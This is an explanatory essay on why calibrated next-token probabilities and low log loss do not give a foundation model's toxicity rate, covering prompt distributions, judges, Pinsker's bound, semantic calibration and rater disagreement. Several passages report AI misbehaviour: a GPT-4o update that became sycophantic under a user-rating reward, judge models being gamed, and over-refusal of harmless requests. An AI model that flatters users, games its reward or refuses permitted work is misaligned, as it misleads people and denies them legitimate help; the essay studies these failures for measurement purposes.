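# Measuring toxicity and other deployment metrics in foundation models trained on a different loss

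## What a language model is trained to do and what its deployer needs to know

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. The large ones belong to a class called foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that named the class, treats training as one of several stages. It is followed by adaptation and deployment, and a system reaches the public only at deployment.

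The deployer, who runs that last stage, has practical questions. Toxicity is a standard example. A company that opens an assistant to the public will want to know how often its replies contain insults, threats or slurs. If 0.5% of replies do, then a million replies a day include about 5,000 toxic ones. A quantity like this is a deployment metric. Training a language model also produces many numbers, but they measure other things.

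### Tokens and the probability of a reply

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The tokenizer usually keeps a common word as one token and splits a rare word into several. In an example from *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), the name "Mangione" becomes two tokens and "flugelhorn" becomes four. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that 100 tokens make about 75 English words.

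Given a prompt, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply ends. The probability of the whole reply is therefore the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on (Wagner and Abend, 2025, *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*). Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has arrived and the reply is "Not yet." If the model gives "Not" a probability of 0.5, then "yet" 0.4 and the full stop 0.9, the reply has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

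A long reply has a tiny probability even when every token in it is likely. A hundred tokens with probability 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 2 in 10 billion. The probability of one particular toxic reply is therefore of little use to a deployer, who needs the total probability of all toxic replies. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin toss. A user who asks about the toss wants the probability of heads, but many different sentences can report heads. Adding up their probabilities requires a rule that assigns each sentence to an outcome, and the model's probabilities do not include that rule. The rule is easy to write for a coin toss, but writing it is most of the difficulty in measuring toxicity.

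### Log loss and calibration

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to reduce its log loss. The log loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it when predicting the next token. For example, if the model gave the three tokens of "Not yet." probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its losses would be 0.69, 0.92 and 0.11 (in natural logarithms), an average of 0.57. If it had given "yet" a probability of only 0.01, the loss on that token would have been 4.61.

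The loss formula has no term for what the text means. If the training text contains an insult, the loss is lower when the model predicts the insult well, just as it would be for a line from a recipe.

Log loss rewards accurate probabilities, because a model's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the true frequencies. If one token follows a certain phrase 70% of the time and a second token follows the other 30%, a model that gives the first token a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61. The expected loss rises to 0.76 if the model is overconfident and gives the first token 0.9, and to 0.69 if it hedges with an even split.

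This is why pretrained models tend to show next-token calibration, which means that when the model gives a token probability *p*, that token comes next a fraction *p* of the time. For example, in 1,000 cases where a calibrated model gives a token probability 0.7, that token comes next in about 700. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration in terms of the loss, which would be easy to reduce if the model were miscalibrated, and pretraining should already have made the easy reductions.

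Measurements support this. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) took each model's top guess at tens of thousands of positions, sorted the guesses into 15 bands by confidence, and compared the confidence in each band with the share of guesses that were right. The average gap was small, between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for ten models of the open Pythia family and between 0.6 and 1.3 points for thirteen base models from Alibaba's Qwen family. This test covers only top guesses, so it is narrower than the definition above.

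Calibration is a weaker property than it sounds because, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out, a predictor can have it while ignoring the context altogether. A program that always gives each token a probability equal to its frequency in some body of text, such as 0.04 for "the" if it makes up 4% of the tokens, is perfectly calibrated but useless for writing a sentence. Calibration here describes how well the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in text.

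### What post-training changes

A pretrained model continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on ideal replies written by people or by existing models, still using log loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. A reward signal may come from a program that checks the answer, from users' ratings, or from a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to score how well a reply shows some desired behaviour. Recipes have grown long, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Amazon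 with eight stages, each starting from the model that the previous stage produced.

An assistant's probabilities are thus no longer estimates of how often people write a given sentence. In Wagner and Abend's example of a coin that favours heads, a model of the outcomes should give heads its true probability, say 0.6, while a model rewarded for correct guesses should guess heads every time. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues covers only models trained on log loss or a similar penalty, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after training on a reward, though it does not rule it out.

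There are several reasons not to use a training reward as the deployer's missing measurement, even though it too judges replies. The reward usually combines many qualities into one score, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. It scores replies to training prompts, and ranking two replies does not measure how often a bad one appears in use. Training also pushes the model towards whatever the scorer favours, including its mistakes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a judge which is itself a model can be "flattered and fooled". Chang and colleagues put the preference reward last in their training stages because they considered it the easiest to game and wanted the model to spend the least time training against it.

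OpenAI's account of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows the difference in practice. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model became markedly sycophantic, flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI thinks the new reward probably contributed, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The model had done well on the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the company had to withdraw the update within days.

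### The toxicity rate

That rate, or the corresponding one for toxicity, has a simple definition. Write *c* for a prompt (including any earlier conversation) and *y* for a reply. The toxicity rate is

$$T = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim Q,\; y \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\big[h(c,y)\big] = \sum_{c} Q(c) \sum_{y} p(y \mid c)\, h(c,y).$$

We measure toxicity by drawing many prompts from *Q*, having the model reply to each, scoring each reply 1 if it is toxic and 0 if it is not, and averaging the scores.

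*Q* is the prompt distribution, the mix of inputs over which the average is taken. Suppose 90% of an assistant's prompts are ordinary and draw a toxic reply 0.1% of the time, while the other 10% are hostile and draw one 4.1% of the time. Its true toxicity rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 4.1% = 0.5%. If hostile prompts rose to half of the total, the rate would be 2.1%, with no change in the model. Test sets often deliberately use a different mix of prompts from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company built its main safety tests around difficult cases and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

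*p* is the system that turns a prompt into a reply. Pretraining creates it and post-training modifies it. Strictly, *p* should be the whole system that users interact with, including its standing instructions and any filters that block a reply before it appears. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says that a model capable of toxic output might be tolerable if suitable precautions are taken downstream. OpenAI ran the Astra safety tests without those outer safeguards, which is sensible for checking the model itself, but the resulting rate is for a different *p* from the one users interact with.

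The judgement *h* is 1 if reply *y* to prompt *c* is toxic and 0 otherwise. It depends on the prompt as well as the reply because the same words can be abuse in one conversation and a requested translation in another.

Pretraining supplies only *p*. The training text does not show what this assistant's users will ask, so it does not give *Q*, and it has no agreed labels that would give *h*. Good calibration provably does not make up for the lack of either. Even with *h*, the sum is too large to compute directly, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>500</sup> different replies of 100 tokens. In practice, people estimate it by collecting a sample of some thousands of prompts, generating replies and counting how many get the label.

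Many other deployment metrics have the same form, with a different *h*. For sycophancy, *h* is 1 if the reply flatters the user or agrees with them against the evidence. For false statements, OpenAI's Astra card uses a response-level hallucination rate, where *h* is 1 if the reply contains any factual error. For an image generator, *y* is a picture and *h* is 1 if the picture is unsafe. Image generators are commonly trained to remove noise from pictures, and the loss for that task, like log loss, does not measure safety.

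Sometimes *h* is trivial. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a training reward unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures, so that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. Here *h* is a word search, which makes almost no errors, but nobody measured the increase until a researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked for a count. The prompt mix also mattered. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so a test that left it out would have missed most of them.

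A word search can't determine whether a reply is toxic. A list of slurs would flag a reply that explains why a word is offensive and pass a politely phrased threat. A person or a model has to judge the reply, and published measurements differ in what they use. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, used Perspective API, an outside classifier that estimates the probability that a text is toxic. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) used 100 toxic prompts and counted the replies that a different classifier scored at 0.5 or higher. For its GPT-5 model, OpenAI had language models grade replies against its content policy. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) came closer to the full formula by taking recent real conversations as *Q*, having the unreleased model write new replies, and estimating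 how often unwanted behaviour would occur after release.

All of these substitute a proxy for *h* in the formula. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* explicitly defines toxicity as the share of outputs that Perspective API classifies as toxic. That number is an exact measure of the classifier's output, but as a measure of how often a model abuses people, it is only as accurate as the classifier. Anyone who needs a toxicity rate, or has to judge someone else's, therefore has to ask who supplies *h* and how far to trust the resulting number.

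## Why calibrated next-token probabilities do not give a toxicity rate

Log loss and calibration are easy to measure because any text the model has not seen supplies the correct next token at every position. Measuring toxicity requires a judge to decide whether each reply is toxic. A few short calculations show that the toxicity rate does not follow from the numbers training already produces, and that no loss, however low, guarantees a low toxicity rate. Adding up the model's own probabilities over all toxic replies would give the rate, but someone still has to decide which replies are toxic.

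### The same uncertainty with opposite meanings

Researchers often measure a model's uncertainty about the next token by its entropy, which is the log loss the model would have on average if its own probabilities were correct. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a model continues "Your letter was" with "kind" 60% of the time and "awful" 40% of the time. Its entropy is

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 = 0.673 \text{ nats}.$$

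Another model has the two probabilities swapped, so its entropy is also 0.673 nats. If "awful" makes the reply toxic, the model that gives "kind" a probability of 60% has a toxicity rate of 40%, and the other has a rate of 60%. If each model learned from text with the same proportions as its predictions, both are perfectly calibrated and have an expected loss of 0.673 nats.

The rates can differ by much more than this. A model that writes "awful" 0.5% of the time and one that writes it 99.5% of the time both have an entropy of 0.0315 nats.

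Entropy, expected loss and calibration error depend on the probabilities and on how often the predicted tokens appear, but not on which word each probability belongs to. If "kind" and "awful" are swapped in both the model and the text it predicts, all three stay the same, but the toxicity rate changes. A formula that uses only these three numbers would give the same toxicity rate for the original and swapped models, so it would be wrong for at least one of them.

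Testing both models on the same text removes the symmetry, but it doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the next word in the test text is "kind" 60% of the time and "awful" 40% of the time. A model that gives "kind" a probability of 0.40 has an expected loss of about 0.75 nats, and so does a model that gives it 0.78. Their toxicity rates are 60% and 22%. The loss measures how far each model is from the text, but not whether it errs towards abuse or politeness. Measuring that requires *h*, the judgement that marks a reply as toxic, which in this example only has to identify "awful" as the bad word.

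Measuring the loss on a collection of toxic texts does not give a toxicity rate either. Someone has to label those texts first, and the loss then shows how well the model predicts abuse that is already under way, not how often the model starts it.

### Calibrated tokens can make uncalibrated replies

Calibration is a property of single predictions, averaged over many positions, whereas a reply is a sequence. Suppose the data contain only two texts, AB and BA, each half the time. A model that ignores the context gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both positions. Each token appears at each position in half the texts, so these predictions come true half the time and the model is perfectly next-token-calibrated.

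Yet the model writes AA, AB, BA and BB a quarter of the time each. If the words A and B are harmless on their own but BB is an insult, the toxicity rate is 0% in the data and 25% in the model's output. If AB is the insult instead, the rate is 50% in the data and 25% in the output.

Log loss does reveal this particular model's error. The model averages 1.386 nats per text, while one that had learned that the two tokens always differ would average 0.693. A stricter form of calibration, which requires correct probabilities after each context separately, would also detect the error. A model that met this requirement would give whole replies correct probabilities too, since a reply's probability is the product of its token probabilities. But this is the same as requiring the model to reproduce the data distribution exactly, which nobody can check on real text because most long contexts occur only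 once.

Real models are far better than a coin, but their errors also build up over a sequence, because a model is trained to predict one token after a stretch of human text and in use continues from its own slightly faulty output. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared a model's log loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates, which are equal when the model matches its data. They tested base models (pretrained models without post-training) from four families, with between 0.5 billion and about 70 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and computer code. The loss per token stayed flat or fell slightly over the course of the human texts, while the entropy per token rose further and further above it in the generated texts. On prose, this gap grew about as fast for the large models as for the small ones.

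This comparison is stricter than next-token calibration, but it does not account for meaning either. It would not detect the problem with the coin model, for which both quantities are 1.386 nats.

*GLaM* (2021), Google's paper on its large language model of the same name, compares the toxicity of human and model text. The researchers took the openings of 10,000 human-written sentences, generated 25 continuations of each, and compared these with the original endings. The more toxic the opening, the more toxic the model's continuations were, while the human endings became slightly less toxic. The human trend comes partly from how the dataset's creators selected sentences. The researchers also let the model choose only among the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so the result does not describe its full distribution. They needed a classifier, Perspective API, to detect the difference in toxicity.

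### A large rise in toxicity can cost almost no loss

Since log loss caught the coin model, a deployer might rely on it in place of calibration. It is a poor detector of rare toxicity, however. Take a model *p* and change it so that, after any prompt, it replies as before 99% of the time and otherwise produces a purely toxic reply from some distribution *t*. The changed model gives a reply *y* to a prompt *c* the probability 0.99 *p*(*y*|*c*) + 0.01 *t*(*y*|*c*). This is at least 0.99 *p*(*y*|*c*), so

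$$-\ln\big[0.99\,p(y\mid c) + 0.01\,t(y\mid c)\big] \;\le\; -\ln p(y\mid c) + 0.01005.$$

The expected loss rises by at most 0.01005 nats per reply. If replies are 500 tokens long, that is about 0.00002 nats per token. For an assistant with a true toxicity rate of 0.5%, the same change nearly triples the rate, to 0.99 × 0.5% + 1% = 1.495%. At a million replies a day, the number of toxic replies rises from 5,000 to 14,950.

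A careful comparison of the two models on the same text could still detect a rise of this size, because the rise is nearly the same on every ordinary reply. But the comparison would not reveal the cause, because mixing in 1% of cake recipes would also raise the loss, by at most the same amount.

The calculation adapts one about images that Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) present in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* and credit to van den Oord and Dambre. They consider a mixture that samples from a good image model 1% of the time and from a bad one, such as a white-noise generator, 99% of the time. Nearly all its images are noise, but its log loss is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, per image higher than the good model's. The losses of competing models can differ by thousands of nats, even for 32-by-32-pixel images. Over a 500-token reply, 4.61 nats is about 0.009 per token,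 so a model that wrote abuse 99% of the time could have a loss only that much higher than a harmless model's.

Theis and colleagues also show the reverse. A program that stores its training pictures and reproduces them with imperceptible noise makes convincing pictures, but its loss is very poor on pictures it hasn't stored. They conclude that people should test a generative model directly on its intended application.

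They note, however, that their mixture can still fill in the missing part of a picture well, because the visible part shifts most of the weight to the good component. Similarly, if the toxic component generated whole conversations, an ordinary prompt could rule it out before the reply began. The example above avoids this by mixing in the toxic replies after the prompt. A model with a low loss may therefore behave well or badly on ordinary prompts.

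### What a near-optimal loss guarantees

There is one result that connects loss to toxicity without any labels. The gap between a model's expected log loss and the lowest achievable loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. Call it *D*, in nats per reply. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits how far the two can differ in the probability of any set of replies, including the toxic ones:

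$$|T_{\text{model}} - T_{\text{data}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}.$$

Here *T*<sub>data</sub> is the toxicity rate of the replies that follow the same prompts in the data. The guarantee holds for every definition of toxicity, but it is useful only if *D* is extremely small, as the table shows for 500-token replies.

| Gap per token (nats) | Gap per reply (nats) | Largest difference in rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
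| 0.01 | 5 | 158 percentage points, so no limit at all |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 points |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16 points |
| 0.0000001 | 0.00005 | 0.5 points |

A cleverer inequality would not rescue the 0.01 row. Suppose 0.5% of the replies in the data are toxic. Imagine a model that writes the same toxic replies and the same harmless ones, but gets the proportions badly wrong, so that 99% of its output is toxic. Its divergence from the data is

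$$0.995\ln\frac{0.995}{0.01} + 0.005\ln\frac{0.005}{0.99} = 4.55 \text{ nats per reply},$$

or 0.009 per token. So a model with a gap of less than 0.01 nats per token really can be toxic almost all the time.

Even a strong guarantee would be hard to use. The lowest achievable loss is the entropy of human text, which nobody knows. As Cao and colleagues explain, researchers estimate it from the losses of their models, which are upper bounds on it, so they cannot use that estimate to tell how far those models are from the minimum. The inequality also only places the model's rate near the data's rate, and someone has to label the data to find the data's rate. Post-trained assistants are also harder to cover because developers no longer train them to match any one body of text.

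### The rate that the model's own distribution implies

These arguments concern summaries of a model's probabilities, but the complete set of probabilities does imply a toxicity rate. Given a rule that sorts replies into toxic and harmless, the rate is the total probability of the toxic replies, provided the software draws tokens with the model's probabilities. The rate is never zero for a model that gives every possible text some probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes this observation about false statements and adds that they will be rare if their total probability is small.

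The best defence of calibration starts here. Nakkiran and colleagues, whose explanation of next-token calibration came up earlier, also asked when the implied probability of a whole class of replies is calibrated. Their central tool is a collapsing function *B*, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one of *K* classes. For the question "What is the capital of France?", *B* could put "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" in one class and all the ways of saying "Rome" in another. The model's probability for class *k* is the sum over the replies in it:

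$$\pi_c(k) = \sum_{y:\,B(c,y)=k} p(y\mid c).$$

With two classes and *B* = *h*, the probability of the toxic class is the inner sum in the formula for the toxicity rate.

The model's confidence on a question is the probability it assigns to its most likely class. The model is *B*-confidence-calibrated if the rate at which that class is correct matches the confidence, so that, for example, it is correct on 70% of the questions where the confidence is 70%. When *B* groups replies by meaning, Nakkiran and colleagues call this semantic calibration.

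Perfect *B*-confidence-calibration has been proved equivalent to a kind of local optimality of the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its likeliest class of replies on a group of questions, but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every reply in that class whenever the confidence is 70%, and raising the probabilities of all other replies to compensate, would reduce the expected log loss by 0.023 nats per answer. A model is perfectly *B*-confidence-calibrated on a distribution of questions and answers exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its expected log loss there.

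If a model had this property for *B* = *h*, and harmless replies were the more likely class for every prompt, the model's average toxicity rate would equal the rate in the data. This would be a much stronger result than Pinsker's inequality gives.

The argument that pretraining produces this property is partly conjecture. Nakkiran and colleagues again assume that pretraining has made the easy improvements, so their argument requires this correction to be easy. A language model has to make the correction token by token, so to produce fewer Paris-type answers it must adjust its first token. This is easy only if the model can predict, before it begins, which class its answer will fall into. They prove that the correction is simple to compute given such predictions, but they do not prove that training finds it.

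Correcting a model's toxicity rate also lowers the loss less when toxicity is rare. If the model's rate is 1% and the data's is 0.5%, the correction lowers the loss by only 0.0015 nats per reply, about a fifteenth of the reduction in the 70% example. The theorem still holds, but it is less safe to assume that training has already made this correction.

### The experiments on semantic calibration

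Nakkiran and colleagues predicted from the theory that base models should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. They also predicted that post-training with rewards can break this calibration, and so can chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. A model that reasons this way often can't predict its answer until it has finished reasoning.

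The paper reports over 650 evaluations of models from four families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from four datasets: school mathematics, harder competition-style mathematics, trivia, and factual questions selected for difficulty. Each model answered each question 50 times, and the replies were grouped with *B*. The largest group's share of the replies was taken as the model's confidence, and that group's answer was checked for correctness. Different prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or a chain of thought.

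Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. More accurate models were no better calibrated. To check the mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons to base Qwen models to predict the spread of the model's final answers from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the underlying model tended to be well calibrated.

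Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. For one Mistral model, the base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers with log loss were fairly well calibrated. A version further trained by direct preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs, was much worse, which suggests that this last step was responsible. Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement learning in their November 2025 preprint, but to instruction tuning in general in their abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICLR.

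The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier work tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, and so could not separate the effect of the training from that of the format.

Chain of thought worsened calibration on mathematics, though not always by making models overconfident. Base models were underconfident, since their most frequent answer to a school problem was almost always right but often led by only a modest share of the 50 replies.

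This is good evidence that a model trained only to predict tokens can have meaningful probabilities for whole classes of replies. But a deployer would still need a judge, because *B* was not part of the models under test. For mathematics, the researchers wrote a program to extract the final answer. For trivia and factual questions, they used a separate language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to decide which replies meant the same thing. For toxicity, *B* would have to be a classifier, a judge model or a person, which is the kind of estimator the deployer hoped to avoid.

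None of the four datasets tested toxicity, either. A factual question usually has one correct answer, and two people can agree on whether "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are the same, but toxicity has no answer key. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026), a benchmark of long scientific answers, notes that the earlier evidence covers only short answers to single-step questions. Measuring a toxicity rate also requires finer precision. With 50 replies per question, the smallest nonzero share is 2%. An average error of half a percentage point would be excellent calibration on these tests, but it is as large as the toxicity rate of the 0.5% assistant.

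Calibration also depends on the distribution of test questions. Strictly, the theory applies only when the questions come from the training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining data are broad enough for models to behave as if this were true on ordinary datasets, but they would expect an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Prompts from an assistant's users may be another exception, since the training text may contain few like them and some are meant to provoke abuse.

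More fundamentally, estimating a toxicity rate doesn't require calibration. Calibration helps with trivia because the user wants to know whether an answer is right, and a calibrated confidence gives the odds without the user having to look it up. A deployer who asks about toxicity wants to know what the model writes, and once *h* is available, they can estimate that by sampling replies and judging them. Calibration would add only that the model is toxic as often as the people who wrote comparable text in its training data.

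Developers usually want a model to be less toxic than its training data, and if they succeed, the model is miscalibrated on toxicity for a good reason. Kalai and Vempala describe the same trade-off for false statements, where post-training reduces them but makes the model less calibrated.

### Recognising toxic text and writing it

Some of the confusion arises because "calibrated for toxicity" can also describe how a model classifies text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* explains calibration with the example of a model that gives each of 1,000 sentences a 0.7 probability of being toxic. If the model is well calibrated, about 700 of them are toxic. People or other models have already written these sentences, and the model under test classifies them.

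Classifying and generating use different parts of a model's distribution. When a model classifies a sentence, the prompt contains the sentence and a question about it, and the measurement depends on the probability of one label, such as "toxic". When a model generates a reply, the prompt is whatever the user wrote, and the measurement depends on the total probability of all toxic replies. A model can therefore be excellent at classification and still write abuse in 0.5% or 5% of its replies, or classify no better than chance and never write an insult.

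The benchmark measures calibration and toxicity separately. It measures calibration on a task in which models detect toxic comments, and uses Perspective API to score the toxicity of the text they generate. For news summaries, where there is no fixed set of labels to predict, it reports toxicity but not calibration.

Someone can combine the two tasks by asking a model to judge its own replies. Its label probabilities could then estimate *h*, but only if they are accurate on those replies. Good calibration on a set of public comments does not establish that they are.

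### What token probabilities mean

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word calibration much more broadly, and argues that many familiar faults of language models are forms of miscalibration. It distinguishes four kinds. Probabilistic miscalibration is a failure to follow a distribution that the prompt specifies, as when GPT-4o, asked for a random number from 1 to 10, chose 7 more than 60% of the time. Semantic miscalibration is confidence that does not track correctness. In distributional miscalibration, a model's answers cover too little of the range of valid ones, and in metacognitive miscalibration, the model misjudges its own competence. The paper puts refusals of harmless requests in this last group, and attributes them to the model implicitly overestimating the probability of harm.

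Hu and colleagues propose asking, for any failure, which distribution the model produces and which one it should match. This suits toxicity well, because a deployer could set a target of, say, one toxic reply in 10,000 and compare the model's output with it. But a good score on next-token calibration does not show whether the model meets that target, and they do not claim that it does. They distinguish calibration from alignment, meaning whether behaviour follows human goals or preferences, and accept that a model can improve in one without improving in the other. They also acknowledge that measurement in open-ended text is only as reliable as the definition of the target.

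The framework's weakness is its breadth. Hu and colleagues call it diagnostic rather than causal, but when they answer objections they treat a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty as the shared cause of all four kinds. That can't fully explain toxicity, because a model could represent its uncertainty perfectly and still produce insults as often as they appear in its training text. But they are right that moving the judgement to an outside filter does not remove the problem, since the filter also makes errors.

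A deployer may have no calibration figure to use. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, looked at the public reports for nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want developers to publish such results, and think this is possible now for tasks with checkable answers. They say researchers still have to work out what confidence and correctness mean for open-ended text.

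Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, question whether token probabilities should count as beliefs about the world. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so language models lean towards describing bananas as green. As in the coin example, an assistant rewarded for correct answers departs from the true odds, because it should name the most likely date of birth every time, even if that date is only 40% likely to be right. A high token probability then reflects a policy for answering, and Wagner and Abend regard the usual complaint about overconfidence as a "category error".

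Hu and colleagues see the same concentration of probability as damage from post-training. The semantic calibration experiments show that it often happens, but whether it is a fault depends on how someone wants to use the probabilities.

The dispute matters less for a toxicity rate, because the objection is to using token probabilities for events in the world, such as a coin toss. A toxicity rate describes the model's own output, and for that purpose its token probabilities are correct by construction. Calculating the rate still requires a rule for deciding which replies are toxic.

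Wagner and Abend recommend instead having a model state probabilities explicitly in its answer, which they call second-order prediction. This makes sense for the coin, although they concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated. It is much less promising for a model's own behaviour. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model was told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time. The model could repeat the figure, but its probabilities for producing "heads" did not match it. A model's stated rate of insulting people could be just as far from its actual rate.

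The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls second-order prediction the "only theoretically sound method", but the full preprint makes an exception for the "dedicated training of a separate probability estimator". A classifier trained to recognise toxic replies is such an estimator.

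## Deciding what to count as toxic, in which unit and over which prompts

Classifiers, judge models and human raters all need a definition of toxicity to apply. The deployer has to choose that definition, the unit to count (replies, conversations or users) and the prompts to include. Any of these choices can change the measured rate severalfold even if the model stays the same, so the deployer should write them down before labeling starts.

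### From a concept to a labelling instruction

People use "toxic" to mean rude, threatening, hateful or against a company's rules, and these categories only partly overlap. A threat can be polite in tone. "You're an idiot" is rude but is not hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as race or religion. Courteous instructions for committing fraud may still violate a company's policy. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and found that some used its toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or model safety without acknowledging the difference.

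In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) borrow a social science method for turning a vague concept into something people can measure, using text that demeans social groups as their example. The first step is to choose the groups and an explicit definition, such as text that dehumanises people or threatens their sense of dignity. Two readers could still apply that definition very differently, so the next step is to list patterns they can find in a text, such as comparing a group to an animal, an object or a disease. After that, someone writes labelling guidelines that define each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and tests them on raters to find the ambiguities.

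Writing the list of patterns down separately lets people with no technical background object to it. In the example, a colleague might notice that the list leaves out common slurs, and disabled people might add that calling them "inspirational" can be demeaning. Wallach and colleagues think AI researchers often skip this step. For two widely used stereotype tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, crowdworkers received only a general definition and had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

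Small changes in wording can also change which comments count as toxic. Perspective API's public definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, its raters could label a comment toxic if it met either condition.

The labelling question for DICES-990, a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot, is too broad to measure toxicity alone. As *SimBench* (2025) describes it, 173 raters from the United States and India judged the last chatbot reply in each of 990 conversations. They answered yes, no or unsure to whether the reply was unsafe for any reason, including violence, explicit material, unsafe advice, slurs, stereotypes, false claims and conspiracy theories. The question is reasonable for measuring overall safety, but the share of yes answers is not a toxicity rate,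 because a yes could mean a slur or a wrong date.

### Disagreement between raters

Some disagreement comes from raters' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 short posts. The more strongly people endorsed statements from a scale of racist beliefs, the less offensive they found the anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.51). Those who thought hate speech does serious harm found the same posts more offensive (0.45). The same pattern appeared in a second study with 173 people and 571 posts. The researchers gave no definition of toxicity because they wanted personal opinions. Detailed instructions might reduce the disagreement, although they cite earlier work in which raters who had a definition still disagreed widely.

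Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, measured how often members of a targeted group disagree with outsiders about what is toxic. They recruited 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Six people, three of them from the targeted group, rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

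Members and outsiders reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders usually saw more harm than members did, but for posts about Asian people they more often missed harm that members saw. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly, ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group. The posts were machine-written statements about minorities, and 40% of them were toxic, so raters would disagree much less often about an assistant's replies, most of which are plainly harmless. The few doubtful replies could still have a large effect on a rate as low as 0.5%.

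Suvarna and colleagues want members' judgements to be the standard. They asked whether a post would be toxic to the group, which its members are better placed to know. Their classifier experiment adds less support than it seems to. A model trained on members' labels was right 75.2% of the time and one trained on outsiders' labels 72.3%, but the researchers tested both against members' labels.

The deployer needs a rule for combining the raters' votes. Suppose all raters would flag the same 0.4% of the assistant's replies, and another 1% are borderline, so that each rater independently has a 20% chance of flagging each of them. With three raters per reply, the toxicity rate is 0.89% if one flag is enough, 0.50% if at least two are needed and 0.41% if all three are.

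### Context

Suvarna and colleagues also showed raters many of the posts with an invented comment before and after each one. This context tended to change labels from harmless to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and Black people, and from toxic to harmless for posts about the other groups.

With an assistant, the most important context is what the user asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that 86.8% of replies to difficult prompts complied with OpenAI's policy on hate, down from 94.3% for the previous model. OpenAI investigated and found that the score reflected requests to translate hateful text, which its policy allows. Quotation causes similar errors. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective API flagged replies that argue against hate speech, as well as slurs that members of a group have reclaimed.

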